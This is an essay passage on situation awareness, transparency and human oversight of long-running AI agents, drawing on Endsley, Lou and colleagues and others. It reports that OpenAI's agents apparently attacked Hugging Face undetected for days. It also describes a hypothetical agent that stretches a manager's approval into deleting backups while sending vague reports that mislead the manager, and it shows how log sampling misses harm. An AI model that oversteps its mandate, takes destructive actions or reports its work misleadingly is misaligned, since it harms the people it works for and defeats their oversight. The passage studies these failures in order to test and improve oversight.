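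According to *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, a transparent system should show the information it has perceived, how it interprets that information, what it projects will happen, its current state or mode, its goals, and how well it can perform in the present and coming situations. Perception, interpretation and projection match the three levels of SA, applied to the machine's data. Showing everything at once would create the overload that worried Woods and Sarter, so designers have to choose what to show.

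Endsley cites two meta-analyses, one by van de Merwe and colleagues and one by Wickens and colleagues, which found that transparency improved SA and trust and reduced out-of-the-loop problems. She does not say how large the benefits were. Vogl and colleagues' experiment with Army aviators suggests the opposite, but their transparent display combined live status with an explanation, so it is unclear which caused the harm.

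It is less clear that explanations help. Endsley cites several studies that found benefits, but notes that current methods have often helped developers more than users. Druce and colleagues found that people easily formed very inaccurate mental models of AI systems, and that these were hard to correct. People making real-time decisions may also be too busy to read an explanation. It makes sense to show live status during the task and save most explanations for training or review, though the evidence does not yet show how much of either is best.

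Both kinds of information can be wrong. BlueCruise's monitoring system classified a driver as attentive with medium to high confidence when he had barely looked at the road. Displaying a confidence level helps only if the system is usually right when its confidence is high, which someone has to test. Generative AI can give a fluent reason for its action where an autopilot shows a mode label, but Lou and colleagues point out that users may find it hard to tell whether the reason is true.

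### Agents that work alone for hours

An agent that works through the night takes its operator further out of the loop than any autopilot in this history, because the operator may not be watching at all. The National Academies report calls one such arrangement "on the loop". The person isn't expected to step in before an error happens, because the system acts too fast or handles too much data, but can switch it off or change how it behaves afterwards. This describes the job more honestly than asking someone to monitor what they cannot follow, but it means accepting that some errors will take effect first. In July 2026, OpenAI established that its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, but not until days after the attack.

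Lou and colleagues apply team situation awareness theory to people working with such agents. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. They describe three uncertainties about an agent: which actions it will take, whether its output is well founded, and whether the same regime will govern it next time. Any of these can change after the operator's last check.

People in a human team compare notes and correct misunderstandings, so repeated contact normally brings their understanding of the situation closer together. Lou and colleagues argue that repeated contact with an AI agent could have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent asked to cut a company's computing costs decides early on that old backups are waste. It reports that it is "removing unused storage", and the manager approves. The agent stores the approval as a preference and applies it more widely. Each report makes the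 manager more confident. The manager and the agent would still agree on the present state of the work, but they would expect different things to happen next. Lou and colleagues use "projection congruence" for the degree to which the person and the AI expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. In Endsley's terms, it compares the two at Level 3.

The argument describes one way oversight can fail, but not how often it does. An agent could also ask what counts as unused, and a manager could put backups off limits at the start. How specific the reports are probably determines whether they bring people and agents together or drive them apart.

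Records alone may not give the operator SA. Suppose the agent takes 300 actions overnight, three of them harmful, and the manager checks 30 at random in the morning. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful action is about 27%. A manager who read all 300 could still miss the harm, since Bainbridge observed that operators keeping a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The data would be available, but their observability, in Woods and Sarter's sense, would be low.

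Researchers can test the comparison between agents and autopilots by adapting SAGAT. They could stop an agent partway through a job, hide its reports and ask the operator what it has changed, whether any of the changes went beyond the instructions, and what it will do next. If the software keeps a complete log, they can score the first answer exactly. To score the prediction, they would need to let the agent continue from the same point several times, because it may not take the same path twice, and an operator who correctly describes one likely course should not lose credit when the agent takes another.
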